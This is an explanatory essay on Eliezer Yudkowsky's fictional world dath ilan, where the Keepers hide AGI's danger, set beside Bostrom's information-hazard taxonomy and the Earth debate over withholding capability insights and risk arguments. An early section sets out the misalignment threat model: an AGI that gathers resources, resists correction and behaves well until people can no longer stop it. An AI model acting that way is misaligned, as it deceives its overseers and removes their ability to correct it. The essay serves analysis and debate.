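# Secrecy about the danger of AGI in dath ilan and in real information-hazard debates

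## What are dath ilan, AGI and information hazards?

Dath ilan is a fictional world that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence, introduced in 2014 and has since developed in online posts and long collaborative stories. Its people are human but far better than people on Earth at coordination, which means acting together to achieve what none of them could alone. Their world government and an order of specialists called the Keepers hide from everyone else that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible and could destroy dath ilan.

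Researchers on Earth argue over milder versions of the same policy. Some withhold discoveries that might speed up AGI development. Others doubt it is wise to tell the public how dangerous AGI might be. In both disputes, they use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard" for the harm that spreading true information can do.

### The fiction and its texts

The first text is an April Fools' Day post that Yudkowsky published on the blogging site Tumblr in 2014. He "confessed" that he was an average man from dath ilan who had woken up in Eliezer Yudkowsky's body. He also confessed that none of his ideas were original, as *Dath Ilan*, an entry in LessWrong's encyclopedia, summarises the joke. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, and helped edit the entry. On 1 April 2021 he played the part again, answering readers' questions on Facebook. Ben Pace copied the exchange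 to LessWrong as *I'm from a parallel Earth with much higher coordination*.

In 2021 Yudkowsky also began to use dath ilan in glowfic, fiction in which two or more authors take turns posting to a forum thread, writing for different characters. Glowfic Wiki's *Glowfic Events and Trends* classes dath ilan as a "medianverse", a setting that shows what a world would look like if its author were the median person in it. Dath ilan has a billion inhabitants and a single civilisation, where schools teach everyone economics and decision theory (the study of how to choose well).

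The main glowfic is *Project Lawful*, also known as *planecrash*, which Yudkowsky wrote under the pen name Iarwain with a co-author who goes by lintamande. It had passed a million words when Yudkowsky (2022) announced it on LessWrong in *ProjectLawful.com*, and it kept growing. Its hero, Keltham, is a young man from dath ilan who dies in a plane crash and wakes in Cheliax, a poor medieval country ruled by Hell. He sets out to start an industrial revolution there, and along the way he explains at great length how dath ilan worked.

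This way of telling the story affects how much readers can learn about what dath ilan hides. Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan* lists only one thread set even partly in dath ilan. Much of what readers learn otherwise comes through travellers like Keltham, ordinary citizens who were never told the secret and can only guess at it from abroad. A few passages have a narrator who knows more.

The setting also changed as Yudkowsky wrote. In the later stories, dath ilan has cut itself off from its own past: it has hidden its old books and mothballed its old cities. The April Fools' posts don't mention any of this, so a claim about dath ilan needs to cite a particular text.

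Governance, dath ilan's world government, is based on delegated votes. Citizens give their votes to a Delegate they can talk to. Delegates pass the votes to Electors, who pass them to Representatives, and nine Legislators sit at the top. At a yearly festival, the population rehearses overthrowing the government.

The Keepers are partly outside this structure and act as a counterweight to Governance. They undergo much harsher training in reasoning than other citizens. Thomas Kwa's *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, a collection of the relevant passages, describes them as "people whose job it is to think carefully about infohazards and other unwieldy ideas". In the 2014 post, the corresponding figures are "the serious people and the shadarak". LessWrong's entry illustrates the Keepers' role with the dath ilani counterpart of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of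 the nuclear chain reaction on Earth. She took her idea for nuclear weapons to the Keepers first and later told Governance.

### AGI and the fear of it

AGI here means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can do. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, and a misaligned system pursues other aims. The blog post *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* traces the open problems of alignment to two tasks. One is creating a mind and shaping what it ends up wanting, and the other is overseeing a mind more capable than one's own.

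The first task is hard because developers do not write a modern system's aims into it directly. They train the system by repeatedly adjusting it so that its outputs score better on some measure, and they keep whatever internal machinery produces good scores. Any such measure is a stand-in for what the developers care about. According to Goodhart's law, a stand-in tends to stop matching the real goal once somebody optimizes hard for it, as when a school that depends on its exam results stops teaching whatever the exams leave out. Yudkowsky describes a sharper version of the problem, "Goodhart's Curse", in which a powerful search through many options tends to land on the ones that the measure overrates.

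More intelligence would not necessarily fix this. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any goal, so a system could fully understand what its makers wanted and still pursue something else.

Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more money, energy and computers, and a system can't reach its goal if someone has switched it off. A misaligned AGI would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist correction, almost whatever its goal was. If it were also much more capable than people, it could behave well until they had no means of stopping it. It might then kill everyone because they were in the way, or because it had other uses for the land, air and energy they live on. The AGI would not have to hate anyone for this to happen, but people would have to fail to notice or fix the problem in time. The argument implies that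 they would get no second attempt.

Critics dispute most of these steps. Training may produce aims close enough to the intended ones, and weaker systems may go wrong visibly while there is still time to learn from them. The review *Planecrash* calls Yudkowsky perhaps the most important philosopher of the century so far, but finds good counterarguments to the most extreme versions of his case about AI. It also judges that his predictions amount to a worldview rather than a tested scientific theory.

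This uncertainty hardly matters inside the fiction, because Yudkowsky can decide that the danger is real and the Keepers are competent. Some readers of the 2021 exchange complained that dath ilan's solution to a problem was often that its people are good at solving problems. On Earth, people have to judge a policy of secrecy while they still disagree about how large the danger is.

### Information hazards

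*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes lies and mistakes, which cause harm in more familiar ways. Bostrom classifies the hazards separately by the kind of harm and by how the information spreads. Four of the six ways it can spread come up often in arguments about AGI.

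A data hazard is a danger that comes from specific details, such as the entry code to a block of flats. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.

An idea hazard doesn't need such detail, because the general idea is enough for a listener who can work out the rest. A thief who hears that a certain make of bicycle lock opens with the barrel of a ballpoint pen doesn't need a diagram. Bostrom points out that a demonstration alone can have the same effect, since once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, every other country knows it can be done.

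An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public. Suppose a school writes to all parents about a dangerous dare that children are filming. Anyone could have found the videos, but most pupils had never heard of the dare until the letter came home. Bostrom explains that somebody who wants to do harm has to search through a huge number of possible methods, and a warning shortens the search. So as defenders get better at identifying their worst weakness, what they write about it becomes more useful to an attacker.

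A signalling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender. An employee who asks how the firm calculates severance pay may lose a promotion as a result. Bostrom gives the example of serious scholars who avoid some topics because those topics attract cranks and they fear looking like cranks themselves, which leaves important questions without good researchers. Talk of machines exterminating humanity carries an obvious risk of this kind.

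Bostrom also applied the idea to his own field, acknowledging that thinking about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future) might do more harm than good, though he hoped that on balance it would not. But he did not consider silence safe either, because a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea can alert adversaries to its value. His example of a ban that backfired is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to stop it.

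He also declined to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, which he said was necessary before drawing conclusions about policy. Calling something an information hazard therefore means that spreading it could cause harm, but leaves open whether anyone should hide it.

The "artificial intelligence hazard" entry in Bostrom's table could mislead a reader who comes to it from dath ilan. His definition, which LessWrong's *Information Hazards* reproduces, concerns the threat from a program's own cognitive sophistication, while the disputes over secrecy concern what people publish about such programs.

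Bostrom's definition also does not specify who suffers the harm, which has caused some confusion. In July 2022 Yudkowsky objected, in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, to using the same word for information that harms the person who hears it and information that may well benefit the hearer but harms everyone else. An example of the first kind is the ending of a novel, which a reader halfway through might pay a penny not to hear. Yudkowsky's example of the second kind is a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Any one person might profit from knowing it, if only by selling it, but society would much rather that nobody knew.

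He wanted to keep "infohazard" for the first situation. For the second, he considered "sociohazard", then preferred a reader's suggestion of "outfohazard", and settled on "exfohazard" because his mind kept changing the word to that. The new word has only partly caught on. One commenter replied that people in biodefence already use "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense and should be free to keep it.

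The difference affects who could agree to the secrecy. A person can ask not to hear the end of a novel, and keeping quiet then does them a favour. Withholding the recipe for a household bomb protects other people from the hearer, who might object with some justification. AGI is an unusual mixture of the two because, if the argument above is right, a person who used the knowledge to build a misaligned system would die along with everybody else. But that person would have to believe the argument to see the knowledge as a personal danger.

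### Capability insights and risk arguments

Two kinds of information about AGI might be hazardous, and people who argue about secrecy do not always distinguish them. A capability insight is knowledge that helps someone build a more powerful AI system, such as a training method that achieves the same performance with a tenth of the computing power. A risk argument is a reason to think that advanced AI is dangerous, and it need not include any information about how to build it. For example, the orthogonality thesis is part of a risk argument, and an engineer could accept it without getting any closer to building AGI.

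A capability insight does harm fairly directly, by letting someone build what they couldn't build before. In Bostrom's terms, it is usually a data hazard or an idea hazard. A risk argument is mainly an attention hazard, because it affects what people want and what they focus on. Someone who hears that AGI could overpower every army on Earth may conclude that it must be stopped, or that it would be good to own. Some participants in these debates have gone further, such as Thane Ruthenis in a December 2022 LessWrong post titled *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*.

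Dath ilan's authorities withhold both AGI techniques and the arguments about AGI's risks, and these two kinds of secrecy also do different harm. If a laboratory keeps a training trick to itself, other engineers cannot use it, but the public can still debate whether anyone should be building AGI. The public cannot have that debate if somebody keeps the risk arguments from it, because it does not know there is anything to debate.

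One sentence can belong to both categories. An example is "An AI system that can do AI research could improve itself faster than its makers can check it." As a risk argument, it explains how people might lose control, since their checking would fall further behind with every round of improvement. To an ambitious builder, it also suggests what to automate first. How useful that suggestion is depends on who reads it and when. A laboratory already working on automated research learns nothing from it, while a government that thought of AI as a better search engine might learn a lot.

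An author could leave out the details that would help someone build AGI and write only that AI "might get out of control". But sceptical readers would then have no reason to believe the warning, because the mechanism that would persuade them is also what a builder could use as a starting point.

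## What does dath ilan hide about AGI, and how?

The fullest account of how dath ilan adopted its secrecy comes from the stories about Thellim, a dath ilani matchmaker who ends up in other worlds. Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilani sandboxes* lists two threads about her among stories by Yudkowsky and three other writers. In this passage, a better-informed narrator describes events a few generations before Thellim's time.

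The highest of the Keepers called the Nine Legislators to a secret meeting. Shortly afterwards, she and the Nine summoned the 324 Representatives, who sit one layer below them in Governance, to an emergency closed assembly. With the Nine standing beside her, she told the Representatives that the universe was colder and more dangerous than people had hoped. She said Civilization, as the dath ilani call their society, would have to turn much of its effort "away from thriving, and toward surviving".

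She proposed slowing or halting several major technologies. Enforcing this would take far more electronic surveillance than anyone had ever considered allowing. She also wanted about a fifth of the world's current and future smart people to pretend to burn out or retire while they worked on a new secret project under maximum security.

The Representatives had to respond without hearing the full reasons. According to the narrator, someone could in principle have explained them, but doing so then would have added a noticeable risk, since Civilization had not yet set up a way to stop the information from spreading.

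The secrecy measures therefore had to be in place before their purpose could be explained. Like a reader told only that AI "might get out of control", the Representatives couldn't examine how the danger would arise, but they could consider who was asking. The Nine owe their seats to different voters, so a Representative might reasonably doubt that all nine would back a hoax. The strength of that reassurance depends on how well elections, Keeper vetoes and markets keep the Keepers honest. The plan evidently went ahead, because later characters remember a dath ilan with slow computers and no public discussion of thinking machines.

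The number of Representatives varies between stories. The review *Planecrash* quotes a description of Governance from *Project Lawful* in which there are roughly a thousand, each representing between 300,000 and 3 million voters. With a billion inhabitants, 324 Representatives would have to average about 3 million people each, at the top of that range. Governance may have grown in the generations between the stories, or Yudkowsky may have changed the figure. In both versions, several hundred politicians would know there was a secret to keep.

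### The people who disappear

The passage doesn't define "smart", but a fifth of smart people is probably a large number. If only the cleverest one per cent of a billion people counted as smart, a fifth of them would be two million.

Retirement is a better cover for one person than for two million. Burnout is a private misfortune, and nobody expects a retired physicist to publish. But with two million retirements, anyone who studied careers might notice that gifted people stop working unusually often, although they would need records from before the project began to know that the rate was unusual. The plan also includes future smart people, so somebody has to keep telling new recruits the secret for as long as the project lasts.

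In an online discussion in September 2021, Yudkowsky said he had written about a world that shut down all progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only in a single hidden base. So dath ilan still pursues AGI, but it lets only one group work on it so that the group can take its time over alignment. Yudkowsky added that Earth "was never going to go down that route". He expected the first group to reach AGI on Earth to have between three months and two years before somebody else built an unaligned one.

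Ozy Brennan's April 2026 fan fiction *dark ilan* imagines what happens to people who discover the secret about AGI. Its hero, Vellam, a cheese inspector of average intelligence, works it out and waits two years before reporting it. He then goes to live in the secret laboratory, where one person in ten had also worked it out alone. The story isn't part of Yudkowsky's canon, but a real concealment on this scale would need some similar arrangement, because people clever enough to discover the secret could help the project and would be dangerous if left outside it.

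### What ordinary people see

Yudkowsky's 2014 April Fools' post gives an earlier, simpler version. Its narrator recalls that dath ilan did not talk about existential risk, and that nobody mentioned nanotechnology, superviruses or advanced machine intelligence. He never heard of any decision to hide anything, but he supposes that the "serious people" and the shadarak had decided that these problems would not get better if everyone was talking about them.

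This silence covers much more than AGI. A narrower one might not have worked, because people free to discuss every other way the world could end would eventually have asked about machines.

The narrator also remembers that progress in computing stalled about ten years before he came to Earth. Having seen what Earth's engineers can do, he is fairly sure that dath ilan could have built faster chips if the serious people had thought it wise. Because of the stall, private inventors lack hardware that an AGI might need. The stall also makes people less likely to think of AGI, since they have little reason to imagine a thinking computer when computers haven't become faster in ten years.

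In a later glowfic, a dath ilani character mentions another restraint without realising it is one. Dath ilan uses prediction markets, where people bet on a policy's effects, and projects that the Keepers bet against mostly don't happen. The Keepers had bet against a bigger effort to teach computer science to average children. The only consequence they named was that people would later vote that it had been a bad idea.

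The character has "absolutely no idea why" they fear this. His best guess is that computer science damages some people's thinking, and that the Keepers would rather not point out how. He adds that the restriction doesn't obviously fit a plan for corrupt world domination. A citizen who trusted the Keepers came up with an innocent reason himself, so they did not have to invent a false one here.

The authorities come close to publicizing the theory of alignment. The narrator of the 2014 post noticed a surprising amount of publicity for "reflective consistency" in decision theory. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would choose to keep its way of making decisions even when it could rewrite it. People also heard a lot about puzzles that begin by imagining an agent that can modify itself, which is a strange thing to teach the public about in a world that never mentions AI.

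He guesses that the authorities wanted as many people as possible to check the basic theory that their AI developers were using. A mistake in the theory could kill everyone, and secret research has few outsiders who might find it in time. Dath ilan gets outside reviewers by publishing the mathematics as a general theory of choice, without mentioning its use in AI. According to LessWrong's entry, the standard theory there is what Earth calls functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky helped to invent.

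In the 2021 Facebook exchange, Yudkowsky said that the authorities present the lessons as being about hypothetical aliens and economies that go wrong, but that the lessons contain a great deal of orthogonality and Goodhart's Curse. These cover stories suit the material, since an alien is a natural example of a highly intelligent mind that wants something unfamiliar, and an economy that rewards the wrong measure is a natural example of Goodhart's law. Dath ilan's annual Alien Invasion Rehearsal Festival may be another cover, because it gives the whole population practice at facing a powerful nonhuman opponent.

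These lessons make the secret harder to keep. Yudkowsky's character said that his education had prepared him to draw many correct conclusions about AGI as soon as anybody mentioned it. That would be useful in a new recruit, but it also means that a single careless remark could reveal the secret to almost any educated adult, so the silence around the lessons has to be nearly perfect.

### The Great Screen

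In the later stories, Keltham calls whatever hides dath ilan's past the Great Screen. LessWrong's entry describes the aim as causally screening off all of history from the present, meaning nothing in the past should still be able to influence what people now know or think.

Some of this serves the storytelling, so not every feature of the Screen has to make sense as a policy. As the entry points out, a dath ilani who lands in a poorer world starts with little idea of what a badly coordinated society looks like and has to learn by experience. Yudkowsky's readers learn along with the character.

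A government that only wanted to hide AGI might still plausibly hide the whole past, because then nobody could tell which part of it mattered. Suppose dath ilan's librarians had removed only the books about thinking machines and the records of early computers. Historians would have found old speculation about every future invention except thinking machines. Economists with any surviving figures would have seen chip speeds climb for decades and then level off at about the time when large numbers of gifted people began to retire. They could have worked out from this what was being hidden.

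Brennan has a Keeper give a related explanation. She tells Vellam that the main hazard is knowing how quickly computers are supposed to improve. Ordinary dath ilani already have self-driving cars and computer vision, so they have seen hints that a general thinking machine is possible. But they believe that computers get more intelligent slowly or not at all, and they would learn otherwise if they looked at history.

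Vellam objects that if computers improved quickly, the period of improvement was short, and the Keepers would have to hide only a century or two before the invention of the computer. They would have no reason, he says, to conceal whether fire came before agriculture. When the Keeper brings up engineered pandemics and nanotechnology, Vellam asks whether those arrived at the same time as writing.

This is a good objection. A defender of the Screen could answer that a cut two centuries back would reveal to everyone that something important began then, but that leak seems small compared with the loss of all recorded history. Brennan jokingly resolves the puzzle by suggesting that the Keepers are really hiding that the universe is full of unaligned superintelligences that people used to make deals with.

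The joke resembles a passage in *Project Lawful*. After Keltham arrives in a world with gods, it occurs to him that dath ilan may once have had gods too, and that the Screen exists to stop people from praying to them. He thinks that keeping the gods and the physics behind them out of every textbook would take a huge effort, but that dath ilan did put that much effort into the Screen.

Keltham's guess about gods is also evidence of what citizens know. He can name the Screen, has a sense of its cost and feels free to speculate about its purpose. That makes it a shallow secret, meaning that people know the secret exists but not what it is. AGI is a deep secret, because the people kept from it don't know there is anything to find out. The shallow secret helps to protect the deep one, because a citizen who notices something odd can attribute it to the Screen or to the Keepers' usual discretion,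 and has no particular reason to think of computers.

### How the travellers work it out

Nobody tells Yudkowsky's narrators about AGI, so they infer the secret, mainly from the silence. When a reader asked in 2021 what the parallel Earth's biggest problem was, his character answered that he would assume it was AGI. His evidence was that nobody ever talked about it, that computing had progressed more slowly than Earth's, and that his general education had happened to prepare him so well for the subject.

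Silence is usually weak evidence of a secret, because people also say nothing about things that have never occurred to them. But the narrator of the 2014 post is certain that dath ilan's serious people had enough imagination to think of nanotechnology, superviruses and machine intelligence. If they did think of these things and nobody mentioned them, somebody must have chosen the silence. Keltham reasons similarly when he wonders why he knows no standard speculations about "hypothetical superagents", an idea that many people could have had and that immediately raises interesting questions.

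But the narrator of 2014 and Keltham notice the silence only after leaving dath ilan, where they had nothing to compare it with. By then the narrator has the memories of a man from Earth, where people discuss AI openly, and Keltham has just met gods. The inference they draw from the silence is also imprecise, since Keltham thinks of gods before he thinks of machines.

The narrator of the 2014 post did not try to copy dath ilan's policy of silence on Earth. He decided that if his arrival had any purpose, it was to deal with Earth's "intelligence explosion", the runaway growth in ability that might follow once AI systems could improve themselves. He looked for support and was dismayed by how slowly it came. Silence had made sense to him in dath ilan because he trusted that serious people there were already working on the problem.

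### The 97% forecast

The 97% figure that readers sometimes cite as dath ilan's chance of solving alignment is, in the story, a forecast about reviving frozen people. Dath ilan freezes nearly everyone who dies, in the hope that a more powerful Civilization will one day revive them, and only about a hundred people a year "die for real". A dath ilani character tells someone from another world that long-range prediction markets, in which the Keepers are allowed to trade, put the chance of revival at 97%.

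He stresses how extraordinary this 97% prediction is. The Keepers apparently think they could make thirty different predictions like it and be wrong once. The 97% is the chance that the preserved people come back, after allowing for everything that could go wrong, including the end of Civilization or a failure to keep the bodies safe.

Revival requires Civilization to survive, so if revival has a 97% chance, Civilization must have at least a 97% chance of surviving AGI and every other danger. In a note to his collection of passages, Thomas Kwa reports that Yudkowsky confirmed a stronger reading of the quotation, that dath ilan would actually solve alignment in 97% of worlds. The market figure alone wouldn't establish this, because a civilisation might also survive by never building AGI.

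Yudkowsky chose the number, so it isn't evidence that secrecy works, but it shows how much he thinks time and coordination could achieve. In the September 2021 discussion, he called Earth's position "incredibly grim" and blamed technical difficulty, given the levels of coordination he considered remotely plausible. Dath ilan faces the same technical problem, but has no competitor a few months behind.

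The character who quotes the forecast infers from the high price that the Keepers must be able to do things nobody else knows about. He finds this reassuring and doesn't ask what the frozen people might need protecting from.

### Could an open society keep such a secret?

In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the 2021 exchange, one reader objected that the setting contradicts itself. The reader couldn't see how dath ilan, whose culture of transparency is supposed to find and repair its own faults, could also contain a completely secret conspiracy to suppress technology. The reader argued that markets make this even harder, because the company with the fastest computers drives the others out of business. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would stop only if every manufacturer agreed to stop it, and the reader called such an agreement "not subtle". The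 reader suggested that the joke might be that an AGI had already taken over.

Another reader replied that the narrator is only an average man, and that the average person on Earth has also never heard of some world-changing ideas that specialists discuss in obscure places. The reader's example was iterated embryo selection, a proposal to carry out many generations of selective breeding in a laboratory by repeatedly making new embryos from the cells of the best ones. The reader argued that if intellectuals were much more willing to accept that some things shouldn't be discussed in public, even people on the fringes would stop discussing them. The reader admitted that the conspiracy had seemed the least realistic part of dath ilan until they started writing the comment.

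The reply explains how an idea could stay obscure, but it does less to explain why chip development stalled. Every chipmaker would have to turn down profits year after year, which is harder than not mentioning an idea. The closed assembly in the Thellim story partly explains how this could happen, because in that story Governance imposes the controls and watches for violations. Chipmakers would then know about the limit, and only the reason for it would have to stay secret. The limit on chips would also stand out less because the controls cover several technologies at once.

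The secrecy works better in the later stories than in the 2014 post. In the post, computers stopped getting faster only ten years ago and history is open, so every adult would remember the earlier progress and could ask why it stopped. In the later stories, the decision is generations old and the records are behind the Screen, so nobody alive has seen rapid progress in computing or can look it up.

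Even then, the concealment is hard to reconcile with how Governance makes rules. In the *Project Lawful* passages that the *Planecrash* review quotes, a Legislator has to read every regulation aloud and accept personal responsibility for it, and when that Legislator retires, another must do the same or the regulation lapses. If the limits on computing are ordinary regulations, then in every generation a politician has publicly taken responsibility for them and has needed an answer for voters who asked what they were for. Hiding old sales figures also does not hide the physics of transistors, and a good chip designer could calculate that much faster machines were possible. Such people would have to accept the limits without an explanation or join the fifth who retire early.

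## Who checks the Keepers?

The politician who takes responsibility for a limit on computing is one of several safeguards dath ilan relies on to keep people in power honest. Most of them appear in *Project Lawful*, in a long lecture on Governance that Keltham heard as a small child and interrupted with objections. The lecture is about ordinary government. Whether its safeguards also work against the Keepers' secret about AGI depends on what a citizen would need to know to use them.

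### Delegated votes

Anyone aged thirteen or over can vote, as can younger children who pass certain tests. A Delegate needs at least 50 votes to take part in the next layer, and each vote beyond 200 adds less and less influence. An Elector combines 50 to 200 Delegates and so represents 4,000 to 25,000 voters. Electors choose Representatives, and the nine candidates with the most votes behind them become Legislators. Once a Legislator has more than twice the voting power of the median Legislator, extra votes add less, which makes it hard for one politician to dominate.

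The groups at the bottom are small so that voters can talk with their Delegates. Dath ilan has found that voters feel powerless unless they know who holds their vote and that person has time to answer them. A Delegate may discuss politics with voters in a forum that the other voters can read, which makes it hard for the Delegate to tell them different stories. Each voter lists three choices and can remove a name immediately, but has to wait sixty days to add one. The delay prevents a charismatic newcomer from taking over the government overnight.

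A voter fed up with slow computers can complain to a Delegate without having to prove anything, and withdraw their vote if the answer is poor. If enough people complain, the complaint should reach a Representative who knows there is a secret behind the limits. But the Representative can't pass the real explanation back down. A Delegate who has never heard of AGI will sincerely repeat whatever harmless reason the Elector gave, and the open forum won't expose it because every voter hears the same reason.

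Voters can therefore oppose the sacrifices that the secret requires, although they can't judge whether those sacrifices are justified. They also have to notice what they are giving up, and people who have never seen a faster computer may not think of theirs as slow.

### One person to blame

The rule that one Legislator answers for each regulation belongs to a wider doctrine called Sole Accountability. Every decision in the executive should have one person responsible for it and a manager who reviews what that person did. The Chief Executive, whom the Legislators appoint, answers for whatever nobody else has dealt with. Keltham reasons that committees and elaborate rules help people avoid blame. He thinks that if you don't trust a power, you should give it to one person, log every use of it and assign someone else to read the log.

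Citizens can ask who made a decision only if they know it was made, so they can ask about a regulation that a Legislator reads aloud but not about a decision made by a closed assembly. The doctrine could still work inside the secret project, where a manager could read the laboratory's logs and catch a careless engineer. But the manager, as part of the project, would be a poor judge of whether it should exist.

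It is also unclear who the one responsible person would be. A citizen who learned about the secrecy later could reasonably blame the highest Keeper, the Nine Legislators or the Representatives. The Keepers are partly outside the chain of managers that ends with the Chief Executive.

Public accounts might reveal more. When Keltham learned that everyone has a share in the rent on the world's land, he demanded his in cash. The adults explained that the money paid for public services, and he asked to see the figures. They gave him an illustrated children's version, and he read twenty-two pages before running off to play. Many dath ilani children ask for these accounts at some point.

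Accounts can help expose a secret because a reader can add up the numbers without knowing what to look for. A project that employed a fifth of the world's smart people would be one of the largest items in any budget. Governance would have to disguise the spending, or the money would have to come from elsewhere, such as from the philanthropists who already top up Governance's budget. A good accountant might find the gap and conclude that somebody was hiding something expensive, but couldn't tell from the figures that it had to do with AGI.

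### The Keeper beside the military

The head of dath ilan's military reports to the Chief Executive and also to a Keeper, who can veto any attempt to dismiss or demote the head or cut their pay. If the Legislators and the Chief Executive agreed to order the military to crush all resistance, its head could refuse and still keep their job and salary. Using this veto would cause a political uproar, but Keepers have a reputation for keeping their promises regardless.

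This safeguard works even if citizens know nothing, because the head of the military can tell from the order itself that something has gone wrong. But it relies on a Keeper to protect the public from Governance, and it offers no protection from the Keepers.

The lecture concedes that the post could be how the Keepers secretly run the military through "talk-control", or controlling people by talking to them. Its answer is that a real conspiracy would use a hidden Keeper, and that if talk-control exists, moving the posts around wouldn't make anyone safer. That may be true, but it gives citizens a reason to stop worrying about the Keepers without a way to find out whether the worry is justified.

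### The rehearsed revolution

The yearly rehearsal is called the Oops It's Time To Overthrow The Government Festival. Sometimes the population has to defeat a "Hypothetical Corrupted Governance Military". In other rehearsals the soldiers are decent people who won't fire on civilians, and the population has to organise a working government by the end of the day without trusting the computer network, any existing politician or any of the "Very Serious People". If you count the festivals, Civilization spends more on being able to defeat its military than on the military itself.

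The rehearsal is meant to make a revolution cheaper and to find out what one would cost. That cost is estimated at about 5% of a year's output, or twenty days' income for everybody. Governance can do roughly that much harm before people would gain by overthrowing it, so every improvement in the rehearsal leaves it less room to misbehave. Children learn to judge Governance by imagining the fair government that educated people would design if they started with none. If the real Governance becomes much worse than that, people should start again.

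However, citizens can only count the harm they know about. If the halt in computing cost dath ilan a tenth of its income every year, and faster computers were safe, a revolution would pay for itself in six months. But nobody would start one, because nobody knows how rich they would have been with faster computers, and the Great Screen hides the records that might help them guess.

Keltham says that under a tyranny everyone would wait for an obvious date, such as a solar eclipse or the end of the year, and then rise up together. This might work even under the surveillance the highest Keeper asked for, because the rebels wouldn't need to send each other messages. But each would need to be confident that the others had noticed the tyranny too. Such confidence is plausible if soldiers are shooting people in the street, but much less so if the complaint is about a secret policy.

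A revolution over some other issue could also be dangerous if the Keepers are right about AGI. The new government would inherit limits on computing without knowing what they were for. The Keepers would then have to explain the danger to people who had practised distrusting Very Serious People every year.

### How the Keepers bet

The Keepers exert much of their influence on policy through prediction markets, as when they bet against teaching more computer science. Traders forecast what will happen if a policy goes ahead, and anyone who thinks the forecast is too gloomy can bet against it for a chance to profit. On Earth, such markets usually cancel the bets and refund the money if the policy doesn't go ahead.

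The Keepers give only one reason, that people would "later vote that was a bad idea", which lets them warn officials about a harm without saying what it is. If officials heed the warning, the lessons never happen and the public has nothing to vote on, even though the stated reason seems to leave the final judgement to them. If dath ilan's markets refund bets on a vote that never happens, as Earth's do, the Keepers also lose no money when their forecast is mistaken or dishonest.

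Keltham admits that if the Keepers were corrupt, "they could in fact be steering Civilization that way". He also says that compiling a public list of their unexplained bets wouldn't be especially helpful. If the Keepers are honest, he is probably right, because a list that repeatedly included computing would reveal the secret. But citizens would need that list to check whether the bets served the Keepers' own interests.

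Other traders can correct a bad forecast only if they have information of their own. One reader of the stories objected that most people who trade on a question connected with AGI don't know the most important fact about it, so the price is really a press statement from the Keepers. Another reader replied that the Keepers need their reputation for honesty so that people will believe an unexplained bet. That is a good defence of the markets as a way for honest Keepers to give advice, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the Keepers are honest.

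Citizens could still check the Keepers' forecasts on questions that eventually get an answer. They wouldn't need to know the Keepers' reasoning to see whether 97% forecasts come true about 97% of the time, and a long run of accurate forecasts would show that the Keepers were competent. But corrupt Keepers could be honest about everything people will eventually be able to check, and lie only about the policies that their bets prevent.

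### Who can still object

Ordinary citizens have only fairly crude ways to check the Keepers. They can vote against burdens they notice, look for gaps in the accounts and score forecasts when they come due. The rehearsed revolution and the rival bets are of little use to them, because both depend on knowing what the Keepers have hidden.

Elected officials who know the secret are better able to check the Keepers. A Legislator can look for flaws in the case for the danger of AGI without trusting the Keeper who presents it, since much of a risk argument is reasoning that anybody can follow. Claims about how close somebody is to building an AGI would be harder to check. If the case doesn't convince her, she can refuse responsibility for the regulations that support the secrecy, and they lapse unless another Legislator accepts it.

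The rules about political careers strengthen this check. A Representative can never become a Legislator, so nobody can offer a Representative a seat among the Nine in exchange for silence. For the same reason, new Legislators don't come from among the sitting Representatives, who may already have gone along with the secrecy. Over several generations, the Keepers would have to persuade dozens of newcomers, any of whom might refuse.

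But this works only if somebody tells the newcomers. If the Keepers decide which Legislators hear about AGI, they can leave out the ones likely to object, and a Legislator who has never heard of AGI wouldn't know she was missing anything.

### A deception that ends

Yudkowsky's 2022 story *Lies Told To Children* describes a deception that is much easier to check. Its narrator grew up in a remote village of about three thousand people, where the teachers said that every sapient life is precious but treated red-haired people with contempt. Officers from Security questioned them, and one red-haired janitor disappeared.

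The narrator finds a red-haired man behind a hill, with blood on his leg, hiding from Security. The narrator helps him escape and then lies to the officer who comes to the door. The officer shows the narrator a photograph of the rescue and asks why. The narrator answers that everyone had learned in class that sapient life is precious, and that nobody had given a good reason to make an exception for red hair. The officer smiles, and the narrator's parents rush in to hug the narrator.

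The village was an experiment Civilization ran to find out how kind its children were and how well they resisted pressure to be cruel. The result would settle a twenty-year-old prediction market with millions of hours of labour staked on it. The parents ask the narrator not to tell the other children right away. The narrator's main response is to demand payment, which the adults agree is fair.

This deception differs from the AGI secret mostly in practical ways. The adults in the village know about it, and they don't all belong to one order. The narrator learns the truth, can complain about it as an adult voter, and tells the story at parties. The market gets an answer, so the traders who were wrong lose their stakes. Finding out later may not make such a deception acceptable, but it does let somebody question it.

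The narrator could also see that something was wrong, because a man was bleeding. People who pass this test might well refuse to help a tyrant, but they might not notice the harm if the Keepers were mistaken about AGI, since the victims would be people who missed out on inventions they had never heard of. The test might even make them easier to fool. A child who learns that the worst thing in the village was a well-meant test has some reason to expect a kind explanation next time, as Keltham finds one for the bet against computer science.

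The parents add that Security doesn't really exist, and that if it ever did, people should overthrow the government immediately. Somebody would have to run the surveillance in the Thellim story, and citizens who found out might decide to overthrow the government.

### A secret behind the secret

In Brennan's fan fiction *dark ilan*, officials who know about AGI may still be kept from a second secret. Vellam, the former cheese inspector, already lives in the secret laboratory when he begins to notice things that AGI can't explain. For example, he has to construct the data himself to discover that every trade route avoids a triangle of the Pacific. A Keeper later confirms that there is a second conspiracy, about superintelligences that already exist. The secret about AGI is a comparatively safe one that the Keepers can use to test people's character.

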